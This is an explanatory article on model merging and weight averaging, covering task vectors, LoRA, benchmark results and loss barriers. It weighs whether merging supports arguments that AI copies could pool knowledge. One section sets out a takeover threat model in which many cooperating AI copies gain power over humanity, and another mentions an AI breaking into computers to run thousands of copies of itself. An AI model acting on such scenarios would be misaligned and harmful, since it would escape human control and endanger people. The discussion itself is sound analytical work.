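# Model merging and weight averaging as evidence on whether AIs can merge what they know

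## What a model's weights are and what it means to merge them

Model merging means computing the weights of one neural network from the weights of several, with little or no further training. The simplest method is to average the corresponding weights of two networks of identical shape and run the result as a new network. Developers use merging to combine skills without retraining, and much of this work happens outside the large companies. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, puts merges at roughly 30% of the models on a public leaderboard for open language models. Merging also matters to a dispute about AI risk, because some writers argue that AI systems could pool what each has learned in a way that people cannot. So far it has mostly worked between models descended from a common ancestor, and much of the dispute is about how serious that limit is.

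### Weights, training and base models

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. It takes in numbers that encode an input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. The last layer produces the answer, such as a probability for every possible next word. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes. Whatever the model has learned about French or chemistry is stored in the values of these weights, not in a separate store of facts.

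Training sets the values. The weights start out random. A training program runs the network on some examples, measures the error with a function called the loss, and works out for each weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Each weight then moves a small distance against its own slope:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

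Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of each step. Training a large model takes a great many such steps.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches the network to predict text from an enormous general collection. It takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips and produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues training from the base model's weights on a narrower dataset, such as medical questions or Python code, at a small fraction of the cost. A model fine-tuned for one task or domain is called an expert. Two experts fine-tuned from the same base are same-base models. Experts whose pretraining began from separate random numbers are different-base models, even if they have the same architecture (the layout of layers and connections).

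Fine-tuning every weight of GPT-3 produces another 350-gigabyte file for each new task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, which freezes the base model and trains a small correction alongside it. Such a correction is an adapter. Take one layer's table of weights, W, with d rows and k columns. The adapted layer uses

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r (the rank) is tiny compared with d and k. Training changes only B and A. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins exactly where the base model stands.

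Each of GPT-3's attention tables is 12,288 numbers on a side, so an unrestricted change to one involves about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, B and A together hold 98,304. Hu and colleagues adapted two such tables per layer at that rank, which shrank the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 then need about 354 gigabytes of storage, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. On their tests, the adapters performed about as well as full fine-tuning or better. After training, an engineer can store the sum W + BA, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the base. Engineers also call this step merging, but it only joins an adapter to its own base and does not combine separate models.

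### Merging and its neighbours

Crisostomi defines merging as combining independently trained networks directly in weight space, without additional training data and with little or no optimisation. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, add that the merged model needs no more computing resources to run than any one of the models that went into it. Several other ways of getting more out of existing models can be mistaken for merging.

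| Method | What it combines | What it costs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Nothing; it duplicates one model's weights | Storing and moving a file | Several identical models |
| Merging | The weights of several models | Arithmetic on the weights, often with some testing to tune it | One model |
| Ensemble | The outputs of several models | Running every model on every input | All the models |
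| Routing | Nothing, or a fresh mixture for each input | Keeping every expert at hand, and usually training a router | All the experts |
| Distillation | The outputs of one or more teachers, as training material | Running the teachers, then training the student | One student; the teachers are dispensable |
| Exchanging text | Written messages | Running every model and processing what the others wrote | All the models, unchanged |

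Copying a model is different from merging models, though arguments about AI often conflate the two. A copy keeps everything the original has learned, and making one takes only a file transfer. But a thousand copies of one model hold no more knowledge than the original. Merging becomes interesting once the copies have learned different things.

An ensemble leaves each member model unchanged and combines their outputs. For language models, this usually means taking a weighted average of the members' probabilities for the next word. Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) stress in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* that the resources needed to run an ensemble grow in proportion to the number of members. Averaging models' weights generally gives a different result from averaging their outputs. Suppose a very small network multiplies its input by one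 weight and then by another. A model with weights 3 and 1 triples its input, as does a model with weights 1 and 3, so an ensemble of the two also triples it. Averaging their weights gives 2 and 2, so the merged model multiplies its input by four.

Routing comes in two forms. A simple router picks one expert to handle each input. Lotfi and colleagues studied a router that instead blends the experts' adapters in proportions that change with the input, in effect computing a new merge each time. All the experts must stay in storage, and the router can contain more trained numbers than the adapters do.

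Distillation, like merging, produces a single model, but it does so by training. Lotfi and colleagues distilled an ensemble of ten experts into one adapter. The adapter did slightly better than a plain average of the experts' outputs and needed only one run per word, but it took two rounds of training, one to tune the ensemble and one to teach the student. The teacher can have any internal layout, because the student learns only from its outputs. Models that exchange text can also have any internal layout, but their weights don't change, and each can contribute only what can be put into words that the other can take as input. If a developer later trains a model on the transcript, that training is also a form of distillation.

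### A merge with three weights

Suppose a base model has only three weights, and two teams fine-tune it separately, one producing expert A and the other expert B. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task vector, which is an expert's weights minus the base model's weights. It contains only the changes made by fine-tuning.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
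|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Expert A | 1.6 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| Expert B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Task vector of A | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Task vector of B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Plain average of A and B | 1.3 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| Base + 1 × (sum of task vectors) | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

The last row is an instance of task arithmetic, whose general recipe is

merged model = base + λ × (task vector of A + task vector of B)

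with λ a scaling factor. Setting λ to one half gives the plain average exactly, and with n experts the plain average corresponds to λ = 1/n. So plain averaging waters down every change: only A moved the first weight, and the average keeps half of that move. With λ = 1 the merged model keeps all of it. The third weight is more awkward. A lowered it, B raised it, and the sum ends up above the base value, on the wrong side from A's point of view. This is interference, the loss of one expert's ability because another expert's changes conflict with it. No single value of λ cures it, and in practice people try several and keep the one that scores best on held-out examples.

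Crisostomi partly explains why adding differences gives a sensible result. If each expert takes just one gradient step, computed over its whole dataset, its task vector is −η times the gradient of its own loss. Adding the two vectors with λ = 1 therefore gives the same step from the base as training on both datasets together, with their losses summed. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and from the second onward each expert computes its gradient at different weights, so the sum only approximates joint training, with an error that grows with the square of the learning rate.

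These methods match weights by position, so they require models with the same architecture and assume that each position does the same job in both. Networks trained from separate random starts may have equivalent units in a different order. For this reason, Song and Zheng rate a shared pretrained starting point as the most important single condition for merging language models.

One can merge adapters by averaging the products BA, or by averaging the Bs and the As separately and then multiplying the averages. The second method adds cross terms that pair one expert's B with another's A. Lotfi and colleagues tried both on experts that shared a base and the same initial adapter values. Averaging the products did slightly better, but the difference was small enough that they used the second method throughout, since it takes fewer resources.

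### What counts as a successful merge

Researchers most often judge a merged model by comparing it with the experts. They divide the merged model's score on each task by the score of the expert for that task, then average the ratios. An average of 100% means that, on average, the merged model is as good as having all the experts and knowing which one to use. By this measure, Ilharco and colleagues kept 98.9% of the experts' accuracy when they merged pairs of image classifiers, and 91.2% in their best merge of all eight.

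Those numbers need a baseline for comparison. On the same eight tasks, the largest base model they tested averaged 64.8% accuracy before any fine-tuning, and its experts averaged 94.0%. The base model would therefore score about 69% on the relative scale, so only scores above that show what a merge has retained. The experts' scores may not be the upper limit, either. Of the 256 experts that Lotfi and colleagues examined, 58 were not the best available model for their own task.

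*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also compared merged models with the experts they were made from, but on a larger scale. The researchers fine-tuned five experts from each of eight base models in Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, one each for mathematics, coding, following instructions, languages and safety. Across the eight base models, plain averaging kept a mean of 83.1% of the experts' performance and task arithmetic kept 87.2%. The gap was much wider on one of the smaller Llama models, where plain averaging kept 57.0% and task arithmetic 72.9%. On one Gemma model, task arithmetic reached 104.6%, which may reflect weak experts as much as a strong merge.

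Some studies compare the merged model with the base model or the best single expert instead. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), task arithmetic beat the base model more reliably as the number of experts grew, and could also beat every individual expert. TIES, a more elaborate method that discards small and conflicting changes, scored close to the base model. The tests covered general abilities such as answering commonsense and science questions. A merged model can score higher on these without keeping much of each expert's specialized knowledge or skill, so this result is weaker evidence of pooled expertise than it first appears.

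A harder comparison is with one model trained on all the data at once, because it tests whether learning separately and then merging can replace learning everything together. The argument about pooled knowledge depends on something close to this. In tests by He and colleagues, joint training generally did better on the five target subjects, particularly where the tasks did not conflict and the data could be balanced. The merged models kept more of the base model's general knowledge. Merging saved little computing overall, since training several experts takes about as much as training one model on everything, but it has the advantage that teams can work separately without sharing their data.

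Other studies report ties. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests merges of two experts that had learned by trial and reward to carry out tasks in simulated apps. The base model completed 6.6% of the tasks, while the experts, the merges and the jointly trained model all completed between 12% and 16%, with no statistically significant difference among them. A benchmark this coarse could easily miss a real gap of a few points. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) studies a model that picks labels for texts such as support tickets. A model averaged from four others scored 0.4 points below joint training on public benchmarks and 1.9 points above it on 156 tickets in mixed languages. That lead amounts to three tickets, and two joint training runs that differed only in their random seed were also 1.9 points apart.

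The ensemble is an even stricter standard because it keeps every expert whole, so comparing a merge with it gives some idea of what is lost by combining the experts into one set of weights. Lotfi and colleagues ran all the comparisons in one setting, with ten experts from a single small base model and 256 language tasks. The plain average of the ten beat a single adapter trained on all the tasks but did worse than every ensemble they tried. Tuning the proportions of the merge narrowed the gap without closing it, though the ensemble needs ten runs of the model for every one that the merge needs. Routing did better than any ensemble and fell just short of an ideal selector that knows in advance which task each input belongs to.

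## The claim that AIs can merge what they know

Writers on AI risk discussed merged minds before anyone had merged a large language model, and most of them were not thinking of weight averaging. They make different claims. Some describe copies of one AI that stay synchronised while they learn. Others describe copies that separate, specialise and later recombine. A bolder claim is that AIs with separate origins could merge too, and the boldest is that merging loses nothing. It matters which writers make which claim, because evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

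### Copies that stay in step

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known statement of this claim when he left Google in May 2023. He told the BBC, in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, that digital systems differ from people because many copies can run the same weights, learn separately and share their knowledge instantly. He compared them to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns. In a talk that MIT Sloan reported, he contrasted this with the long and painful process of getting another person to understand quantum mechanics.

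In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk, Hinton described how AIs can merge what they know. Thousands of "identical digital agents" each study a different dataset and then average their weight changes. In the abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, from June 2025, he described copies of "exactly the same neural network" averaging their weights, which he said makes them millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. He explained the process again in June 2026, in the podcast interview behind Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. According to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, each copy works out its own weight changes, and then they all change by the average. With a trillion connections, he said, the copies exchange something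 like a trillion bits.

In symbols, n copies start with the same weights w. Copy number i studies its own data and computes a change Δᵢ. Every copy then adopts

new weights = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

The copies are identical again and ready for the next round. Because they all started from w, averaging their changes gives the same result as averaging their weights, so Hinton can describe the process either way.

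The mechanism depends on the copies being identical. The tiny network with weights of 3 and 1 triples its input, and so does a second network with weights of −3 and −1. Suppose both are trained on data in which the right answer is slightly more than triple. A small step moves the first network's weights to 3.01 and 1.03, so that it multiplies its input by about 3.10. The same step moves the second network's weights to −3.01 and −1.03, with the same improvement. But the two changes average to zero, so if the networks pool them in Hinton's way, neither learns anything. Two identical copies of the first network would both have moved to 3.01 and 1.03, and averaging their changes would have kept the whole improvement.

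Even among identical copies, averaging falls slightly short of what Hinton described to the BBC. If only one copy in 10,000 meets some fact, averaging divides the resulting weight change by 10,000 before the other copies receive it. An engineer could add the changes up instead, but then any change shared by most copies would be thousands of times too large. Averaging works best for lessons that appear in many copies' data, because the weight changes they produce reinforce one another, while changes from the quirks of each dataset tend to cancel. A rare fact may still reach all the copies if it comes up round after round.

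Hinton offers the mechanism to explain why chatbots know so much more than any one person, so his claim is mainly about training. *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the established arrangement as one in which a model learns during a training phase and is then used with frozen weights. A million copies of a chatbot with frozen weights have no weight changes to average, whatever they encounter in conversations.

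The philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a similar arrangement in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a billion copies of one AI program synchronise their databases from time to time, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Bostrom wrote of swapping data files and did not mention averaging. The difference matters because a database can add one copy's entry without diluting it.

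Soltoggio and colleagues suggest two measures that suit this version of the claim: how much better n agents perform than a single agent after a fixed time, and how much sooner they reach a fixed level of performance. Gains that grow in proportion to n would support Hinton's claim, while gains that level off after a few dozen copies would count against it. If the copies needed near-constant communication, the claim would hold only for copies with very fast connections. Hinton's comparison with 10,000 people needs a separate test, in which one copy sees a fact and the others then answer questions about it.

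### Copies that separate and recombine

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes something looser in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. An AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, runs the company. It constantly sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they have learned from customers, engineering decisions and markets. Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

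Patel's claim is more ambitious than Hinton's because these copies learn different things between exchanges and nothing keeps them identical. He contrasts his imaginary executive with Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. He adds that absorbing knowledge need not mean naive updating and averaging, and could also happen through written summaries, internal representations that models pass to each other directly, or precise edits to the weights. Of these three, only the edits come close to merging in the strict sense, since the summaries and shared representations are forms of communication.

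Patel's firm may well need these other routes. He expects the specialised copies to be distilled, and likens them to small models that draft text for a larger one to check. If the copies are smaller than the original, their weights don't match up one-to-one with the original's, so the two sets can't be averaged.

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) discuss the related case of uploads, which are hypothetical human minds running as software. They suggest that someone who wants to think about several things at once might make a copy of themselves and join minds with it. They write that giving every train of thought access to the same memories would require combining the changes each has made to the synapses. This resembles adding task vectors, which Ilharco and colleagues tried on artificial networks ten years later. Sotala and Valpola leave most of the details open, including whether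 two joined minds could separate again without damage.

Experiments on same-base experts test this version directly, since each expert is a copy of the base model trained on something different. He and colleagues found that simple merging methods kept, on average, 83% and 87% of expert performance, which partly supports the claim. Patel's firm would need better results, because its copies might learn on the job for months and the firm would have to merge them repeatedly. A loss of 5% per round, if it compounded, would leave about 60% after ten rounds. The most informative experiments would therefore vary how long the copies learn apart and how many times they are merged. If merging got steadily worse with either, the claim would hold only for brief separations.

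### AIs with separate origins

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed what digital minds might be able to do that people cannot. For example, once one mind had mastered a skill, it could share that skill with all the others as a self-contained module. In the extreme case, which Sotala takes from an earlier essay by Bostrom, a whole population relies on a handful of shared modules and its members learn very little themselves. Sotala does not restrict this to copies of one mind, but he says it works only if skills can be split into modules. He adds that this advantage, along with several others, shrinks if digital minds turn out to be hard to understand and modify.

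Task vectors suggest that a model can be modified without being understood. Nobody needs to know how a model writes Python to compute its task vector and add it to another expert. But a task vector is a poor substitute for Sotala's self-contained module, because it can interfere with other task vectors and is only meaningful relative to the base model it came from.

Sotala and Valpola go further, since no two people's brains start out with the same connections. They give the example of an economist who joins minds with a physicist. Some link between the two fields might be visible only to someone with deep knowledge of both, and neither expert would know to ask the other about it. They propose to connect such minds through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain. They think joining brains would take at least millions of connections, judging by the 200 to 250 million nerve fibres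 that link the two halves of a single brain. One implant they cite had 96 electrodes.

Once wired together, a brain and an exocortex would have to learn what each other's signals mean, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take at least days and more likely months or years. People who had all learned a standard interface could then link up quickly, much as strangers can talk if they know the same language. For machines, that initial learning would be a long period of joint training, which falls outside merging as Crisostomi defines it.

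In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected the idea that any two machine minds could transfer memories directly. He wrote that this would require standard formats for representing knowledge, and he ruled it out for the first generation of uploads. He also doubted that knowledge could be downloaded from one living brain to another, because each brain stores higher-level knowledge in its own way. Separately pretrained networks could easily have the same problem.

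Soltoggio and colleagues treat sharing knowledge between separate AI systems as a research aim. They envision many small units that keep learning while in use, store their own knowledge and request specific pieces from one another. Among other things, the units would need a common language. Open questions include what the units should share and when, and how a unit can take in new knowledge without forgetting what it has already learned.

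To confirm that AIs with separate origins can merge, someone would have to combine the weights of two models built from different base models, with little or no further training, and get one model with the distinctive skills of both. The easiest cases are models with the same architecture and similar training data, so repeated failure there would be strong evidence against the claim. Distillation would not count, although it might serve the same purpose.

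### Merging without loss

Patel also makes the strongest claims about fidelity. He says future AI firms will have "perfect knowledge transfer", preserving and sharing every bit of tacit knowledge from millions of copies. Sotala and Valpola expect that anything one of the joined minds can consciously recall will eventually be available to the others. Hinton's comparison with 10,000 people suggests much the same, but he is more careful in his written abstracts, where he mentions only efficient sharing.

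The claim that AIs can merge what they know is false for present methods. When Ilharco and colleagues merged eight image classifiers, their best merge kept 91.2% of the separate classifiers' accuracy, and larger losses are common. Future methods would still be limited by storage. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each can hold at most 16 trillion bits. If two million copies each learned one megabyte that no other copy had, storing it all would leave no room for what the model knew before.

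A firm could get around this by enlarging the model or by keeping the knowledge in files, and Patel stresses how cheap storage has become. But tacit knowledge usually means having a feel for something, which is different from looking it up in a file. In a footnote, Patel wonders whether AIs would want to pass everything on. He suggests that sending messages in a limited set of symbols might be better, because the narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into insight.

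A single clear, repeatable loss refutes the claim that merging loses nothing. Confirming the claim would be much harder, because an average score can hide gaps in knowledge that the benchmark doesn't test. The more useful question is whether the losses are small enough not to matter in practice, which is all the argument about risk requires.

### How the argument about risk goes

None of these writers sets out the full argument for AIs that are no smarter than the best humans. Hinton expects AI to go well beyond that level. Efficient sharing is one of his reasons for thinking that digital minds may soon be much more intelligent than people, and in the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) he discussed how to keep them from taking control and wiping out humanity. Sotala comes closer. If digital minds as a group became better than humanity at achieving their goals, and those goals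 were very different from humanity's, he thinks most people would consider the results very bad. Patel writes about business and not about catastrophe, but he insists that the collective advantages of AIs have nothing to do with raw intelligence. Put together, their points give an argument like this:

1. AIs will match the best human experts in most of the work that brings power, such as science, engineering, business and persuasion.
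2. Very many copies of such an AI can run at once.
3. The copies can pool what they learn, so that each soon has the knowledge of all.
4. The copies have common goals and cooperate without the rivalry and free-riding that weaken human groups.
5. Together, therefore, they would have more power than any group of humans.
6. If their goals conflicted with human interests, that power would put humanity in grave danger.

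John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, examined Sotala's survey in a 2013 post for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. He thought Sotala had made a reasonably powerful case that AIs would have decisive advantages over people. But he called the links from those advantages to doom, or to explosive growth in intelligence, "a little sketchy", since someone still has to show that they are the right kind of advantages. He also questioned whether AIs would cooperate perfectly, since some capacity for self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine, and even ants in a colony do not cooperate perfectly.

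Danaher left the transfer of skills out of his summary, so his doubts apply to the premise of common goals and the final steps of the argument, not to pooling. Sotala had already conceded part of the point about cooperation. He thought designers might build minds without self-interest, but uploads might cooperate no better than people do today. In that case, being easy to copy could even hurt uploads, because competition among copies would drive their wages down to the cost of running a copy.

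Sotala's article also answers an objection by James Bach. Bach argues that companies, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so advanced AI would give organisations more of a kind of power they already have. Sotala replies that organisations become less efficient as they grow and that small interest groups within them often hijack their goals. Sotala adds that organisations cannot use any of the cooperative advantages that digital minds may have, such as the transfer of skills.

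### What pooling adds to copying

Copying alone can spread any skill that a single AI has. If one AI becomes an excellent surgeon, there can soon be a thousand more. According to Sotala, copying requires only enough hardware to run the copies, whereas transferring skills requires minds that are easy to modify.

But copying cannot combine what different copies have learned. If ten copies each spend a month on a different subject, replacing them all with copies of the best one gives every copy the same subject and loses the other nine. The alternative is to keep all ten specialists, copy each as often as necessary and send every job to the right one. Lotfi and colleagues found that this kind of routing did better than merging in their tests. The specialists could also write to one another as human colleagues do, but much faster. A hundred million expert AIs with common goals would be formidable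 even without merging their weights.

So the argument doesn't need pooling, at least when there are very many copies, but pooling matters more when there are fewer. Sotala estimated in 2012 that a digital mind that broke into computers as successfully as the best malware authors could run about 12,000 copies of itself. The estimate rests on guesses about future hardware, but it is still useful to reason with. Twelve thousand experts who can only send each other messages resemble a large company, so Bach's objection has considerable force in that case. If each expert also knew everything the others knew, no company would be comparable.

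The benefit of pooling would also vary with the kind of work. A project that divides neatly among specialists gains little from it. Pooling would help most in cases like Sotala and Valpola's economist and physicist, where the discovery depends on having two bodies of knowledge in one mind. It would also help with knowledge that goes out of date quickly, since a group could spread a new lesson without retraining each specialist separately.

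Merging might strengthen or undermine the premise of common goals. Sotala and Valpola suggest that joining minds could end free-riding by making each member's desires the same as the group's. They describe a merger as a kind of treaty in which each side takes on the other's goals and neither can later break the agreement. However, they do not know whether knowledge can move between minds without values moving too. Two minds that both favour communism might join and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy might also create a flawed mind to join a group and damage it.

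An AI that cared about keeping its goals would therefore have good reason to avoid merging with unrelated AIs. Merging is less risky for copies of a single AI, at least until their experiences make them diverge. Copies also share a base model, so the main technical limit on merging does not apply to them. That limit matters more if the supposed danger is an alliance between AIs from rival companies. If such AIs cannot merge, they would have to rely on ordinary communication and on agreements that either side could break.

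## Why averaging weights works for models with a common starting point

Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one, even if both compute the same function. Training both from the same base model usually prevents this. The reason is easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand.

### Two copies that cancel out

Between layers, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. Network A has one input, x, and two hidden units. One unit multiplies x by 1, the other multiplies it by −1, and both then apply ReLU. The output layer multiplies the two results by 1 and −1 and adds them up:

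ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

An input of 3 gives 3 − 0 = 3, and an input of −3 gives 0 − 3 = −3, so the network returns its input. Network B is network A with its two units swapped.

| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |
| Network B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The swap doesn't change B's output, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. But averaging the two networks' weights pairs every 1 with a −1, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

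This freedom to reorder units is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and the number of orders for a layer of 512 units has 1,167 digits. Every order gives the same function as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. Nothing makes two networks that start from separate random weights end up with the same order, but two experts fine-tuned from one base model both inherit that model's order.

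### The loss barrier

Researchers test more than the halfway point between two models. Let θ_A and θ_B be the full lists of the models' weights, and L the loss. As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B moves in a straight line from model A to model B, and at α = ½ it is the plain average. The loss barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the mean loss of the two models:

barrier = max over α of L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − ½ [L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

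If the barrier is close to zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity. A basin is a region of low loss in which models are connected in this way. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the worst mixture is usually near the midpoint.

This is true of the two small networks. A mixture of A and B in which B's share is α outputs (1 − 2α)²x, which is 0.64x when B's share is 10% and 0 at the midpoint. If the correct output is 1 and the loss is the squared error, A and B each have a loss of 0 and their average has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1.

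The definition requires a straight line because the average of two models always lies on the straight line between them. Earlier studies had found that separately trained image classifiers can usually be joined by a curved path along which the error stays low, but finding such a path takes further optimisation.

### How much history two models must share

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how long two training runs must stay together to end up connected after they separate. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps and made two copies. Each copy finished training on the same images, but in a different random order and with different random alterations to the images. The researchers then measured the error of 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the two copies' weights, and counted the copies as connected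 if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points, averaged over nine comparisons.

Copies made before any training had identical random weights, and so the same order of units. Even so, only the copies of the smallest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, ended up connected. For all the other networks, the error in the middle of the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing.

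Copying slightly later changed the result. On a dataset of small images, copies of one network were connected if they separated after 3% of training, and copies of another after only 1.5%. Two larger networks, trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, needed 20% and 16%. Later copies also have less time to drift apart, which might have explained the finding. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the two smaller networks, giving every copy a full-length training run after the split, and got indistinguishable results.

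For averaging to work, models that start from the same random weights must therefore also share the early part of training, when small differences have large effects. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two identical untrained networks, changed a single weight in one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. The trained networks had a large barrier between them. When the researchers instead disturbed the weights 0.5% of the way through training, the barriers were much smaller.

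Kwok and colleagues also tried reordering the units of one network to match the other, but this did not lower the barriers. They concluded that the two networks had probably learned different functions, though a better method of matching units might find an order that does lower them.

A finished base model is far beyond this sensitive period. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) applies the finding to language models on the grounds that fine-tuned versions of one model share a long training history and differ only by a last, much smaller update. The inference has a gap, because Frankle and colleagues trained both copies on the same images, while experts learn from different data.

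The experiment also suggests that the common-ancestor limit may be looser than it first appears. One of the ImageNet networks did four fifths of its training after the split and still ended up connected. Perhaps two developers could start from one partly trained model, do most of their pretraining separately and merge the results. But the experiment used image classifiers far smaller than current language models, so it would be rash to count on this.

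### Do fine-tuned models stay in one basin?

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it twice on the same new dataset of chest X-rays, photographs, clip art or quick sketches. They found no barrier between the two fine-tuned models. Pairs trained from scratch on the new data had clear barriers, even when both models started with the same random weights.

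The fine-tuned pairs were also closer together. On clip art, the distance between the weights of the two fine-tuned models was 178, compared with 822 for the pair trained from scratch. Distance matters because it limits how high a barrier can be. Suppose two models have equal loss and are a distance d apart, and the loss on the line between them never curves more sharply than some number M. Then

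barrier ≤ M d² / 8

With the same M, the limit for the fine-tuned clip-art pair is about 21 times lower. Song and Zheng use a bound of this kind to explain why a shared pretrained model is so important for merging.

Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. On chest X-rays the two distances were 200 and 255, a difference that lowers the limit by a factor of only 1.6. And Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between distance and barriers when they fine-tuned language models. The shape of the loss between the models must matter too.

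*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explored the shape of the loss landscape by adding random noise to the weights of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Scores in mathematics, coding, safety and general knowledge hardly changed up to a certain amount of noise, then collapsed beyond it. Larger models tolerated more noise, which is encouraging for merging. But even a small step in the most harmful direction the researchers could find destroyed every ability they tested.

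A merge moves a model along another expert's task vector, a direction that is neither random nor chosen to do harm. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data was about as safe as adding random noise, but that the safe region was narrower with less similar data. This suggests that merging may work less well for experts that have learned something really new.

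Direct measurements on language models mostly support averaging. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports on a model with 3 billion weights that was split into four branches, each trained on different instructions. The researchers tested 21 points on each line between the weights of two models, covering all six pairs of branches and each branch paired with the merged model. The loss never rose above a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends, so all ten barriers were exactly zero.

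*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports that the barriers between adapters trained on the same base grew steadily with training time but were still below 0.35 after five times the optimal duration. It attributes this limited growth to the adapters' low rank, which restricts how they can change the model. Overtraining may therefore raise the barriers more in full fine-tuning.

There are also clear exceptions. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined many fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model from Google. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the versions had the same base and the same training data, and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of a small new output layer.

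The versions fell into two groups, with low barriers inside each group and high ones between them. Models in one group relied mainly on shared words, so they might classify "the judge thanked the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer thanked the judge". Models in the other group used sentence structure. Further training did not bring the groups together, and the models deepest inside each group became more separated from the other group. Juneja and colleagues found similar groups in tests of paraphrase and grammar. The new output layer may be part of the cause, since it was the only part of the network without a common starting point.

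More pretraining does not always help either. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved at different stages of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They saw the same pattern when they trained OLMo, a larger model, on mathematics problems. A common base makes connectivity likely, but developers still have to check for it.

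### Could reordering explain all the barriers?

Reordering units explains the barrier between the two small networks at the start of this section. In 2021, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that it explains the barriers between trained networks in general. In the version given in *REPAIR* (2022), there is no barrier between any of the solutions that ordinary training finds for a sufficiently wide network on the same task, once their units are suitably reordered. If this is true, separately trained models would be in the same basin after reordering, and merging them would only require finding the right order.

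There was little evidence for the conjecture at first. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) points out that Entezari and colleagues had shown the effect only in a network with one hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits. Their other experiments did not find the right orders, and the results would have looked much the same if the conjecture were false.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes weaker and stronger versions of the conjecture. In the weak version, any two networks can be matched by reordering their neurons, but the right order for a network may depend on which partner it has. In a stronger version, each network has one order that works with all the others. The weak version would be enough to merge two AIs, but pooling the knowledge of a thousand separately trained AIs in a single average would need something closer to the stronger version.

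Mathematicians have proved only special cases. Entezari and colleagues proved one for untrained networks with one hidden layer and random weights. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) extends the result to trained networks with one hidden layer. The proof requires a very wide layer, very small training steps and a few technical conditions on the data and the function each unit applies. Under these conditions, the units behave almost like independent draws from one distribution. With enough draws, nearly every unit in one network has a close match in the other, and reordering the units lines up the matches. The merged network then gives almost the same output as an ensemble of the two.

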